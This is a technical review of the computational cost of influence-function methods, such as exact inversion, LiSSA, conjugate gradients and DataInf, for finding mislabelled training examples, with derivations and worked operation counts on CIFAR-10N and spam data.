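# The computational cost of influence-function methods for detecting mislabelled training examples

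## The detection task, the scores and how their cost is counted

Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or slightly less. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to study outliers in small regressions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning and demonstrated several uses, including finding training examples with wrong labels. Influence functions avoid retraining the model, but their formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every model parameter, which takes a lot of computation. Researchers have since proposed many ways to approximate or avoid that inverse, and these methods differ widely in how much computation they need.

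### Wrong labels and ranked inspection

In supervised classification, each training example pairs an input, such as an image, with a label that the model learns to predict. Some labels are wrong because annotators make mistakes, instruments err, or an attacker tampers with the data. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites empirical estimates that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are incorrect, but the rate varies widely. CIFAR-10N is a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, labelled by crowd workers. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, give its error rate as 9.03% under a majority vote of three annotators, 17.23% with one annotator's labels, and 40.21% with the worst of the three labels for each image.

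*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) assumes that every example has one label and defines the detection task as finding the incorrect labels. This leaves out images on which competent annotators could reasonably disagree. A detection method ranks all n training examples from most to least suspicious. A person then checks the top of the list, or a filter deletes it. The usual measure of success is the detection rate, which is the share of all wrong labels found by inspecting a stated fraction of the ranking from the top.

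Koh and Liang tested the idea on email spam. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, fitted a logistic regression to the word counts, and simulated a reviewer who checks emails in a given order and corrects each flipped label. Over 40 repetitions, the reviewer found the flipped labels after checking fewer emails when they were ranked by influence than when they were ranked by training loss or picked at random. Results also depend on the data. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), influence scores identified over 90% of mislabelled handwritten digits with under 1% false positives, but on chest X-rays the scores of mislabelled and correct examples overlapped much more.

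The inspection budget limits the detection rate. Chhabra and colleagues remove 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set, in their main experiments. The majority-vote version of CIFAR-10N contains about 4,500 wrong labels, so even a perfect ranking could find only 55% of them within that budget. On the worst-label version, which has about 20,100 errors, the maximum is 12%.

### The influence formula

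Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ when the model has parameters $\theta$, a list of p numbers. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i,\theta)$. The formula uses the per-example gradient $g_i=\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$, which is the vector of derivatives of one example's loss with respect to the p parameters. It also uses the Hessian $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$, the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

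Now give training example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z_i,\theta)$. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$ the gradient of this objective is zero:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

Write $\Delta=\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta$ for the shift in the parameters. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$, a first-order expansion turns the left-hand term into $H\Delta$. The other term is $\varepsilon g_i$ plus corrections of order $\varepsilon^2$, which the derivation drops. Solving gives $\Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_i$. To find the effect on a validation example $j$ (one held out from training), let $u_j$ be the gradient of its loss at $\hat\theta$ and apply the chain rule:

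$$I(i,j)=-\,u_j^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

This number is the influence score. A positive score means that more weight on training example $i$ would raise the loss on validation example $j$, so the training example harms that prediction. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted change in the validation loss is $-I(i,j)/n$.

Sign conventions differ between papers. Hammoudeh and Lowd's *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines the score by removal, which cancels the minus sign, so positive scores mark helpful examples. Chhabra and colleagues keep the minus sign in their formula but classify negative scores as detrimental, which contradicts the derivation above. The convention doesn't affect the operation count, but anyone who takes the formula from one paper and the sorting rule from another may inspect the wrong end of the list.

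The derivation also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction at $\hat\theta$, so that $H$ has only positive eigenvalues and can be inverted. Neural networks usually violate this assumption because training often stops short of a minimum, leaving some eigenvalues zero or negative. A common substitute for the Hessian is the average of the n matrices $g_ig_i^{\top}$. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *DataInf* that this average has rank at most n, so it has no inverse when the model has more parameters than training examples.

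The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. Koh and Liang used $\lambda=0.01$ on a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and the predicted changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured by retraining. Many later methods combine damping with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative eigenvalues (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). In the formulas below, $H^{-1}$ stands for the damped inverse.

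The last layer of a classifier is the easiest place to see why a wrong label should produce an unusual score. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient there is the product of the image's feature vector and an error vector, which is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others). Suppose an image shows a dog and the network assigns 95% to "dog" and 2% to "cat". With the correct label, the error vector is close to zero. With the label "cat", it contains −0.98 and +0.95, and the whole gradient is more than twenty times as long. The inverse Hessian then enlarges the gradient further in directions where changing the weights has little effect on the loss over the rest of the training data. The signal weakens if the network learns the wrong label during training, because the error vector shrinks again as the network becomes confident in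 "cat".

### Retraining without each example

The influence score approximates how much the loss would change if one deleted a training example and retrained the model. Leave-one-out retraining measures this change directly, but scoring all n examples takes n+1 training runs. For 50,000 examples and a model that trains in an hour, that is about 5.7 years of computing.

Training is also random, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and the difference can obscure the effect of deleting one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating each effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ requires on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ runs.

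Grens, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions*, timed both approaches on a model that predicts the spectra of exoplanet atmospheres. Computing influence for all five cross-validation splits, each with 6,810 training examples, took 75 seconds. Retraining without just five examples per split took 65 seconds, from which they estimated about 24 hours for the full set, more than a thousand times as long. This is a favourable case for influence functions. The model has 5,000 hidden units with fixed random weights and learns only its output weights, by ridge regression, so the Hessian is exact and one computation of it serves every score. (They measured influence on predictions instead of on losses, which changes the vector $u_j$ and leaves the rest of the formula alone.)

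In their comparison, retraining changed the predictions by more than the influence scores implied, although the two correlated strongly. They differ because deleting an example is a finite change, whereas the formula describes an infinitesimal one. For example, dropping the value $y$ from $n$ numbers with mean $m$ shifts the mean by exactly $(m-y)/(n-1)$, but the influence formula gives $(m-y)/n$. In a regression, the correction needed varies from example to example and is largest for those with unusual inputs. The error matters less for ranking suspicious labels than for predicting the size of the effect.

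### Pairwise, aggregated and self-influence scores

The formula gives one score for each pair of training and validation examples, n times v in all. These pairwise scores are useful for debugging because they show which training examples made which predictions worse. Listing suspicious labels requires only one score per training example, and there are two common ways to get it.

Aggregated scores measure the influence of each training example on the summed or averaged validation loss. Kwon and colleagues use the average, which gives the same ranking as the sum. Harmful and helpful effects can cancel in an aggregated score, so an example that badly damages a few predictions may look harmless if it slightly improves many others. The validation labels also have to be trustworthy, which limits where these scores can be used. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images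 in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that classifiers find difficult, have a wrong label.

Self-influence needs no validation data because it uses the training example's own gradient on both sides of $H^{-1}$, giving $-g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$. When $H$ is positive definite, this score is never positive, so practitioners rank examples by its absolute value. Koh and Liang used self-influence in the spam experiment, where the simulated reviewer had no access to the test set.

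Aggregated scores allow a large saving, because the influence formula is linear in the validation gradient. Summing over all v validation examples gives

$$\sum_{j}I(i,j)=-\sum_{j}u_j^{\top}H^{-1}g_i=-\Big(\sum_{j}u_j\Big)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

The right-hand side calls for the validation gradients only as a total. The calculation therefore runs as follows:

1. Add up the v validation gradients, which takes about vp additions.
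2. Apply the inverse Hessian to the total. This is one inverse-Hessian-vector product, or solve, and it produces a single vector $w$ of length p.
3. Take the dot product of $w$ with each of the n training gradients, which takes about np operations.

Apart from the solve, the computation takes about (n+v)p operations. Pairwise scores need v solves, one for each validation example, and then nv dot products of length p, or about nvp operations. Since the Hessian is symmetric, one could apply the inverse to the training gradients instead, but that would take n solves. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recommends solving on the query side because there are usually far fewer queries than training examples.

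Computing every pairwise score and then adding them up gives the same ranking as adding the gradients first, but takes much more work. Published complexity tables differ partly because some include that avoidable factor of v. The identity requires all the gradients to come from the same parameters, so a method that uses c saved checkpoints has to form a separate sum at each one. It also fails if the method takes absolute values or rescales individual pairs before adding. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that most influence measures add across test examples in this way, though some provably do not. The identity does not help with self-influence because $g_i$ appears on both sides of the matrix, and the direct calculation would take a solve for every training example.

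### A worked example

The experiments of Chhabra and colleagues provide convenient example sizes. CIFAR-10N has n = 50,000 training images. Its 10,000 test images have clean labels and can stand in for a validation set, so v = 10,000. The classifier is a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, and the experiments mostly use gradients from its last layer. That layer takes in 512 features and has ten output classes, so its gradient has p = 512 × 10 = 5,120 entries.

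| Kind of score | Number of scores | Solves | Further operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | nv = 500 million | 10,000 | nvp ≈ 2.6 trillion |
| Aggregated | n = 50,000 | 1 | (n+v)p ≈ 307 million |
| Self-influence | n = 50,000 | up to 50,000 | np = 256 million |

Excluding the solves, pairwise scores take about 8,300 times as many operations as aggregated ones. The ratio is nv/(n+v), which does not depend on the number of parameters and is always below the smaller of n and v. The difference in solves can matter even more. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite reports of several hours for a single test example on deep networks.

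Both operation counts are manageable for the last layer alone. A processor that performs a trillion multiply-and-add steps per second would finish the pairwise products in 2.6 seconds and the aggregated calculation in a third of a millisecond, if moving the data took no time. Under the same assumptions, a whole ResNet-34, with about 21 million parameters, would take roughly three hours for the pairwise products and a little over a second for the aggregated calculation.

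### What the cost figures leave out

Papers usually state running time as a worst-case bound in big-O notation. An algorithm takes O(np) time if, for large enough inputs, it performs at most a constant times np operations. Doubling the training set doubles this bound, but the notation leaves out the constant, which may be 2 or 2,000. An iterative solver that takes s steps, each using b examples, does work proportional to sbp. An author who treats s and b as fixed can omit them from the bound, even though they may account for most of the running time.

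The counts in the table treat one multiplication plus one addition as a single operation, and they exclude the work of computing the gradients. Computing them requires running each of the 60,000 images through the whole network, even if the scores use only the last layer. Wang and colleagues observe that searching for the most influential training examples requires a backward pass over the entire training set, which can make up a substantial part of the total computation.

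A user can avoid repeating that pass by storing the training gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) starts from the fact that, for a fixed model, these gradients do not depend on the query (the example or set of examples whose loss is of interest), so they need to be computed only once. In the worked example they amount to 256 million numbers, or about 1 gigabyte at four bytes each. The full Hessian of the last layer would take up only a tenth of that, and the complete table of pairwise scores would take up 2 gigabytes.

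Storing the gradients for all 21 million parameters would take about 4 terabytes, and storing the Hessian would take well over a thousand terabytes. *LoRIF* (2026) treats storing or recomputing the gradients as a bottleneck separate from the Hessian. According to *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), one can either recompute the gradients at every query, which is slow, or project them down to a much smaller number k of dimensions, which makes the scores less accurate.

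Whether storage saves computation overall depends on how many queries follow, so it helps to count upfront computation separately from computation per query. Leave-one-out retraining is an extreme case because it needs n+1 training runs at the start, but a user who keeps all the models can score a new test example by running it through each of them. Influence functions need little upfront computation but require a new solve for every new test example. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that with enough test examples, retraining may become faster than influence functions.

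Label checking with aggregated scores is the opposite case, because the whole validation set forms a single query and no later queries can reuse the upfront computation. Repeating the cleaning makes little difference, since correcting labels and retraining changes the parameters and leaves both the stored gradients and the solve out of date.

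## Exact inversion and iterative solvers for the Hessian

Aggregated scores treat the whole validation set as one query, so they require solving only one linear system involving the Hessian. Inverting the Hessian directly is exact but feasible only for small models. Iterative solvers approximate the solution through a series of Hessian-vector products, which don't require storing the matrix.

### Building and inverting the matrix

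The Hessian of the average training loss is the average of n per-example Hessians with p² entries each. Building it therefore takes about np² operations and memory for p² numbers, and standard routines then invert it in about p³ operations. Koh and Liang considered this total, np² + p³ operations, too many for networks with millions of parameters. Numerical software usually factors the matrix into two triangular matrices instead of inverting it. Factoring also takes on the order of p³ operations, and each solve afterwards takes only about p².

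In the worked example, the last layer of the ResNet-34 has p = 5,120 and the training set has n = 50,000. The layer's Hessian has 26 million entries and takes up about 105 megabytes. Building it takes 1.3 trillion operations and inverting it takes another 134 billion. A processor that performs a trillion operations per second would need about a second and a half for both, and building takes most of that time because n is larger than p. Adding the same 512 numbers to the weights of every class leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged, so the Hessian has at least 512 zero eigenvalues. It therefore needs damping before it can be inverted, although the loss is convex in the last layer's weights.

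For all 21 million parameters, the Hessian has 441 trillion entries and takes up about 1.8 petabytes. At the same speed, building it would take 255 days and inverting it about 290 years. The running time of inversion grows with the same exponent as that of matrix multiplication. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 putting this exponent at exactly 9/4. Software in use still relies on roughly cubic routines, and a faster routine would not reduce the storage the matrix needs.

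### Hessian-vector products

Iterative solvers need only the product of the Hessian with a given vector $q$. Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute it without the matrix. The method rests on an identity in which $q$ stays fixed during differentiation:

$$Hq=\nabla_\theta\big(\nabla R(\theta)^{\top}q\big).$$

For one training example, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Run the example forward through the network to get its loss, and record the intermediate values.
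2. Run backward to get the gradient, and record those operations as well.
3. Take the dot product of the gradient with $q$, which gives a single number.
4. Differentiate that number with respect to the parameters by running backward through everything recorded so far. The result is a vector of length p, the product of this example's Hessian with $q$.

For example, the loss $\theta_1^2\theta_2$ has gradient $(2\theta_1\theta_2,\ \theta_1^2)$, whose dot product with $q$ is $2\theta_1\theta_2q_1+\theta_1^2q_2$. Differentiating this product with respect to $\theta$ gives $(2\theta_2q_1+2\theta_1q_2,\ 2\theta_1q_1)$, the same result as multiplying $q$ by the two-by-two Hessian.

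A backward pass takes a small multiple of the computation that it differentiates, however many parameters there are. The whole product therefore takes a few times as much computation as a gradient, or on the order of p operations per example. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) describes Pearlmutter's method as reverse-over-forward differentiation, which first computes how the loss changes along $q$ and then runs backward once. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) approximates the product with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Its method shifts the parameters slightly along $q$ and against it, compares the two outputs, and needs three forward passes and one backward pass in total.

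In a linear classifier, the Hessian for one example with input vector $x$ is $\alpha xx^{\top}$, where $\alpha$ is a number, so its product with $q$ is $\alpha(x^{\top}q)\,x$. Computing this product takes about 2p operations, compared with p² for multiplying by the full matrix. If most entries of $x$ are zero, as with word counts in an email, the computation needs only the nonzero entries.

Some networks also allow an exact solve without the full Hessian. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) uses a deep network's layered structure to apply the inverse Hessian directly, with a method that scales roughly like Pearlmutter's Hessian-vector product.

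### Conjugate gradients

To turn products into a solve, write $u$ for the gradient on the query side and consider the function

$$f(w)=\tfrac12 w^{\top}Hw-u^{\top}w.$$

The gradient of $f$ is $Hw-u$, which is zero exactly where $w=H^{-1}u$. If $H$ has only positive eigenvalues, this point is the minimum, so minimising $f$ solves $Hw=u$.

Simple descent is slow because a step in one direction often undoes part of the progress made in another. The conjugate gradient method keeps the earlier progress by choosing each new direction $d$ so that $d^{\top}Hd'=0$ for every earlier direction $d'$. Each step requires one product of the full Hessian with a vector and a few operations on vectors of length $p$.

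Each conjugate gradient step multiplies a vector by the full Hessian, which requires a product for each of the n training examples, so s steps take about snp operations for a model with p parameters. Without rounding errors, the method reaches the exact answer in at most p steps. That would take about np² operations, as many as building the Hessian, but it avoids the p³ inversion and the p² memory. Koh and Liang note that far fewer steps usually give a good approximation, but on large datasets even one step is slow because it covers all n examples.

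### LiSSA

LiSSA (Linear-time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm) uses a small random batch at each step instead of the whole training set. *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, 2016) introduced it for training linear models, and Koh and Liang combined it with Pearlmutter's products so that it also works for neural networks.

The method starts from a series. For a number $h$ between 0 and 1,

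$$\frac1h=1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\dots$$

With $h=0.5$ the sum approaches 2 within a few terms. With $h=0.01$ it has reached only 64 of the required 100 after 101 terms. The same series holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1, and small eigenvalues again make it slow. LiSSA evaluates the series recursively:

$$r_0=u,\qquad r_t=u+\big(I-\eta(\tilde H_t+\lambda I)\big)r_{t-1},\qquad w=\eta\,r_s.$$

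Here $\tilde H_t$ is the average Hessian of $b$ randomly chosen training examples, $\lambda$ is the damping, and $\eta$ is a step size that brings the eigenvalues into the right range. If $r_t$ converges, solving for its limit gives $w=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}u$.

Suppose every step used the full Hessian. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta(\mu+\lambda)$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so $\eta(\mu+\lambda)$ must lie between 0 and 2 for every eigenvalue. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) states the condition for a positive definite Hessian as a step size below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. One large eigenvalue therefore forces small steps in every direction. If an eigenvalue is below $-\lambda$, the factor is larger than 1 and the error grows whatever the step size.

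More steps reduce the error from the starting point, and larger batches reduce the sampling noise. Damping speeds up convergence by raising the smallest eigenvalues, but it also changes the solution. Directions with eigenvalues far below $\lambda$ all get nearly the same weight, $1/\lambda$. With very heavy damping, the solution is close to $u/\lambda$, so the ranking barely depends on the Hessian.

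Each step takes b per-example products of about p operations each, so s steps take on the order of sbp operations. Zhu and Cangelosi point out in their review that memory stays proportional to p. The same formula applies to conjugate gradients, with b = n.

Koh and Liang used single examples (b = 1) and averaged several runs. On handwritten digits, with n = 55,000 and p = 7,840, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates for a logistic regression. Those runs took 50,000 single-example products in total, fewer than the 55,000 in one conjugate-gradient step. A single run was noisier but still found the most influential examples.

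### The cost for each kind of score

From these results, Koh and Liang concluded that a total number of products proportional to n gives accurate results, which means that sb grows with n. It can also grow because of the damping. If a user reduces $\lambda$ in proportion to 1/n as the training set grows, and the smallest eigenvalues are close to zero, the required number of steps rises in proportion to n. Other authors treat sb as a constant. How much this choice matters depends on the number of solves:

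- Aggregated scores cost sbp + (n+v)p. This is of order (n+v)p whether sb is constant or proportional to n.
- Pairwise scores cost v·sbp + nvp, which is of order nvp in both cases.
- Self-influence costs n·sbp + np if every example gets its own solve. This is of order np if sb is constant, but n²p if sb is proportional to n.

The next table applies these formulas to the last-layer example. The first column assumes the program builds and factors the Hessian once, after which each solve takes p² operations. The LiSSA columns are for one run and ten runs of 5,000 single-example steps. They count p operations for each per-example product, although the true count is a few times larger.

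| Kind of score | Build and factor | LiSSA, sb = 5,000 | LiSSA, sb = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated | 1.4 trillion | 333 million | 563 million |
| Pairwise | 4.3 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
| Self-influence | 2.8 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 12.8 trillion |

For aggregated scores, LiSSA needs thousands of times fewer operations than the direct method. For self-influence with sb = n, it needs more than four times as many as the direct method, which computes the factorisation once and reuses it 50,000 times. With all 21 million parameters, the direct method is infeasible. LiSSA with sb = 50,000 would need about 2.3 trillion operations for aggregated scores, or a little over two seconds at a trillion operations per second, but self-influence would take more than 14 hours.

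### How many steps a solve needs

The required number of steps depends mainly on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For LiSSA, Agarwal and colleagues define $\kappa$ as the largest curvature of any single example divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the average Hessian. They prove that $2\kappa\ln(4\kappa)$ steps are enough for their purposes, or about 1,200 for $\kappa$ = 100 and 212,000 for $\kappa$ = 10,000. Their proof also requires averaging a number of runs that grows with the square of a related condition number. In their experiments a small constant number of runs was enough, often just one, and they conjecture that the theoretical number can be reduced to a constant.

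Their guarantee applies to training, where each solve only has to bring the parameters closer to the optimum and later solves can correct the remaining error. An influence score comes from a single solve, so that solve may need to be more accurate.

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analyses influence functions directly and shows that LiSSA is a form of stochastic gradient descent on the function $f$ above. It compares LiSSA with conjugate gradients and with SVRG, a stochastic method that occasionally passes over the full dataset to reduce sampling noise. The table gives the paper's bounds for n = 50,000, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

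| Method | Per-example products | $\kappa$ = 10,000 | $\kappa$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | $n\sqrt{\kappa}$ | 5 million | 50 million |
| Stochastic gradient descent (LiSSA) | $\kappa+\sigma^2/\epsilon$ | 10,000 + noise term | 1 million + noise term |
| SVRG | $n+\kappa$ | 60,000 | 1.05 million |
| Accelerated SVRG | $n+\sqrt{n\kappa}$ | 72,000 | 274,000 |

In the noise term, $\sigma^2$ measures the sampling noise and $\epsilon$ is the permitted squared error. Halving $\epsilon$ doubles that term, whereas the other methods need only a few more steps to halve the error. LiSSA therefore suits rough answers best, and these may be enough to rank suspicious labels.

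Fisher and colleagues also argue that SVRG's advantage mostly disappears if the goal is to estimate influence in the wider population, because the limited sample adds an error that no solver can remove. That argument is weaker for label checking, which looks for errors in one training set. Their theory assumes a convex loss with a unique minimum, so the bounds are only a guide for neural networks.

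For neural networks, Klochkov and Liu derive settings from the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix and its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). They recommend a number of steps equal to about twice the largest eigenvalue divided by the damping, and a batch size of at least about twice the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. For ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, they measured a largest eigenvalue of about 270. With damping $\lambda$ = 5, they recommend 150 steps of 100 images, or 15,000 per-example products. Their table lists a batch size of 5 for ResNet-50, but the formula gives about 87 from their own measurements. The 5 is probably a misprint, since the other entries agree with the formula.

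These modest numbers depend on heavy damping. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, which Koh and Liang used on a much smaller network, the same rule gives 54,000 steps and 5.4 million products for ResNet-18. The two damping values are not strictly comparable because the scale of the Hessian differs between models, but the results still show that a claim of constant sb means little unless the damping is also reported.

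Measuring the largest eigenvalue also takes computation. Klochkov and Liu suggest a random sketch with 5,000 dimensions, which requires one Hessian-vector product per dimension, and they use 5,000 images for each product. That comes to 25 million per-example products, more than 1,600 times as many as the recommended solve for ResNet-18 requires. A user who needs many solves can reuse the measurement for all of them, but aggregated scores need only one solve.

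Preconditioning reduces the number of iterations by multiplying the system by an approximate inverse that takes little compute, which moves the eigenvalues closer together. Wang and colleagues precondition the series with EK-FAC, an approximation that treats the network's layers separately. Their solver takes fewer iterations than the plain series and is more accurate than EK-FAC-based approximations.

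### Divergence and inaccuracy on deep networks

A suitable step size does not guarantee convergence when each step uses only a small batch. For example, suppose that along one direction, nine batches in ten have no curvature and the tenth has a lot, so that a step multiplies the error by 1 nine times in ten and by −4 otherwise. The typical size of the error grows because the average squared factor is 2.5, even though the average factor is 0.5 and the average error therefore shrinks quickly.

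Klochkov and Liu construct a two-class logistic regression for which they prove that the average of many LiSSA runs converges to the right answer, but the expected squared error of a single run goes to infinity. This happens in their example because the batch is too small relative to the Hessian's trace divided by its largest eigenvalue.

Averaging several runs is a poor substitute for a larger batch. On ResNet-18, the same authors found that one run with batches of 100 converged faster than ten averaged runs with batches of 10, which used the same amount of data. One can also make b = 1 safe by choosing a step size small enough for the most sharply curved single example, but this requires more steps, so the saving in sb may be slight.

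Negative eigenvalues are a separate cause of divergence because they leave $f$ without a minimum. Fisher and colleagues found them in the Hessians of their fine-tuned language models and increased the damping until $f$ stayed bounded below during the run. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix also removes the problem.

Experiments on deep networks more often report poor accuracy than divergence. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) used the Iris flower measurements to train networks small enough to allow exact inversion of the Hessian. Scores from stochastic estimation matched retraining slightly less well than exact scores did, and the gap widened with depth. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue also rose with depth, which forces LiSSA to take smaller steps. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) likewise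 states that LiSSA's estimates tend to be inaccurate.

The solver accounts for only part of the error. Even with the exact Hessian, Basu and colleagues found that the rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and only 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the network from 8 to 50 units. A better solver cannot fix this, because the influence formula no longer matches the effect of retraining. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined the earlier experiments and considered the reason for the fragility still unclear. They also questioned the metrics and procedures used to validate influence scores.

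*HyperINF* (2024) reports that users commonly assume the solver has converged after some reasonable number of steps. One can check this directly by multiplying the answer by the damped Hessian and comparing the result with $u$. The check takes one product over the full training set, about np operations, which is no more than the dot products that the scores need anyway.

### The mislabelled-email experiment

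The use of influence functions to find wrong labels goes back largely to Koh and Liang's spam experiment, which used emails from the Enron1 collection and a separate test set of 1,035 emails. When a simulated reviewer corrected labels, ranking the emails by influence also gave higher test accuracy than ranking them by training loss.

The formula for logistic regression shows what the inverse Hessian contributes. Let $e_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the label opposite to the recorded one, and let $x_i$ be the email's word counts. The size of the self-influence score is

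$$e_i^2\;x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i.$$

Training loss depends only on $e_i$. The second factor is large for emails whose words are unusual in the training set. A model can fit such an email closely even if its label is wrong. The email's loss is then low, but the second factor can still move it up the list.

This experiment needs the kind of score that takes the most computation, since each of the 4,147 emails requires its own solve. With sb = n, LiSSA would take about n²p operations. Building and factoring the Hessian and then solving n times takes about 2np² + p³ operations, which is fewer when p is below about 0.41n. For the spam data, that limit is a vocabulary of roughly 1,700 words, though LiSSA can take fewer than n²p operations by skipping words that an email does not contain. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10N, the limit is about 20,700 parameters, and the last layer of the ResNet-34 has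 only 5,120.

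## Closed-form and low-dimensional approximations to the inverse Hessian

Factoring the Hessian is feasible only for small models, and an iterative solver has to start again for every new vector. Other methods replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix whose inverse takes much less work to apply. The replacement introduces an error that extra computation can't remove in most of these methods.

DataInf, EK-FAC and HyperINF ignore the second derivatives that link parameters in different layers of the network, so a layer with m parameters gets its own m-by-m block of the Hessian. An example's influence score is then the sum of its scores in the separate layers.

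### DataInf

Kwon and colleagues first replace each block with the average of the matrices $g_ig_i^{\top}$. For cross-entropy and similar losses, this average has the same expected value as the Hessian if the labels are sampled from the model's predicted probabilities. DataInf uses the recorded labels instead. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) recommends sampling labels from the model, because the matrix built from recorded labels has less favourable properties. In label checking, some recorded labels are also wrong, and the large gradients they produce weigh heavily in the average.

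With damping, the matrix to invert is the average of n matrices of the form $g_ig_i^{\top}+\lambda I$. DataInf swaps the order of the two operations, averaging the inverses instead of inverting the average:

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)\Big)^{-1}\approx\;\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

Each inverse on the right has a closed form, given by the Sherman-Morrison formula:

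$$\big(g_ig_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\Big(I-\frac{g_ig_i^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\Big).$$

Putting this into the influence formula directly would require the dot product of every training gradient with every other, or about n²m operations. For aggregated scores, summing the vectors first avoids this. With $u$ as the average validation gradient, the calculation for one layer is:

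1. Average the v validation gradients to get $u$, which takes vm operations.
2. Compute the squared length of each training gradient, which takes nm operations, and set the damping. Kwon and colleagues use a tenth of the mean squared gradient entry.
3. Compute the vector
$$w=\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i\Big(u-\frac{u^{\top}g_i}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\,g_i\Big).$$
This takes one dot product and one vector addition per training example, or 2nm operations.
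4. Take the dot product of $w$ with each training gradient, which takes another nm.

DataInf needs about 4np + vp operations over all layers, or 1.1 billion in the last-layer example (n = 50,000, v = 10,000, p = 5,120). The earlier estimate for LiSSA with 50,000 single-example products was 563 million, which was too low by a small factor, so the two methods need similar amounts of computation. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that LiSSA can reach the same order. DataInf's practical advantage is that it has no step size or number of steps to choose and cannot diverge.

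The working memory holds only a few vectors of length m, but steps 2, 3 and 4 each need all the training gradients, so a user must either store np numbers or compute the gradients three times. Steps 3 and 4 must be repeated for each new query, so little of the work can be reused. Self-influence uses a different $u$ for every example, so it loses the benefit of summing first.

### How large DataInf's error can be

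Averaging the inverses instead of inverting the average is exact only if all the matrices are equal. Take a model with one parameter and ten training examples, nine with a gradient of zero and one with a squared gradient of 10. The average squared gradient is 1, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the correct inverse is 1/1.1, or about 0.9. The average of the ten separate inverses is about 9.0, roughly ten times the correct value.

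With many parameters, DataInf can also correct for only a small amount of curvature in total. Its approximate inverse is $\frac1\lambda(I-C)$, where $C$ is the average of $g_ig_i^{\top}/(\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2)$. Each of these matrices has trace less than 1, so $C$ does too. Compared with plain dot products of gradients, the fractions by which DataInf shrinks orthogonal directions therefore sum to less than 1, which is enough to almost remove one direction or nearly halve two. The exact inverse has no such limit, because it shrinks each direction with curvature $\mu$ by the fraction $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$. This is close to 1 when $\mu$ is well above $\lambda$, which may be true of thousands of directions.

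Kwon and colleagues prove that the swap changes the result by at most order m² if the gradient entries and the damping are bounded. They measure the change by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Their proof bounds this norm by $1/\lambda^3$ times the average of squared terms, each no larger than the square of a sum of m diagonal entries. Each sum grows at most in proportion to m, so the bound grows at most in proportion to m².

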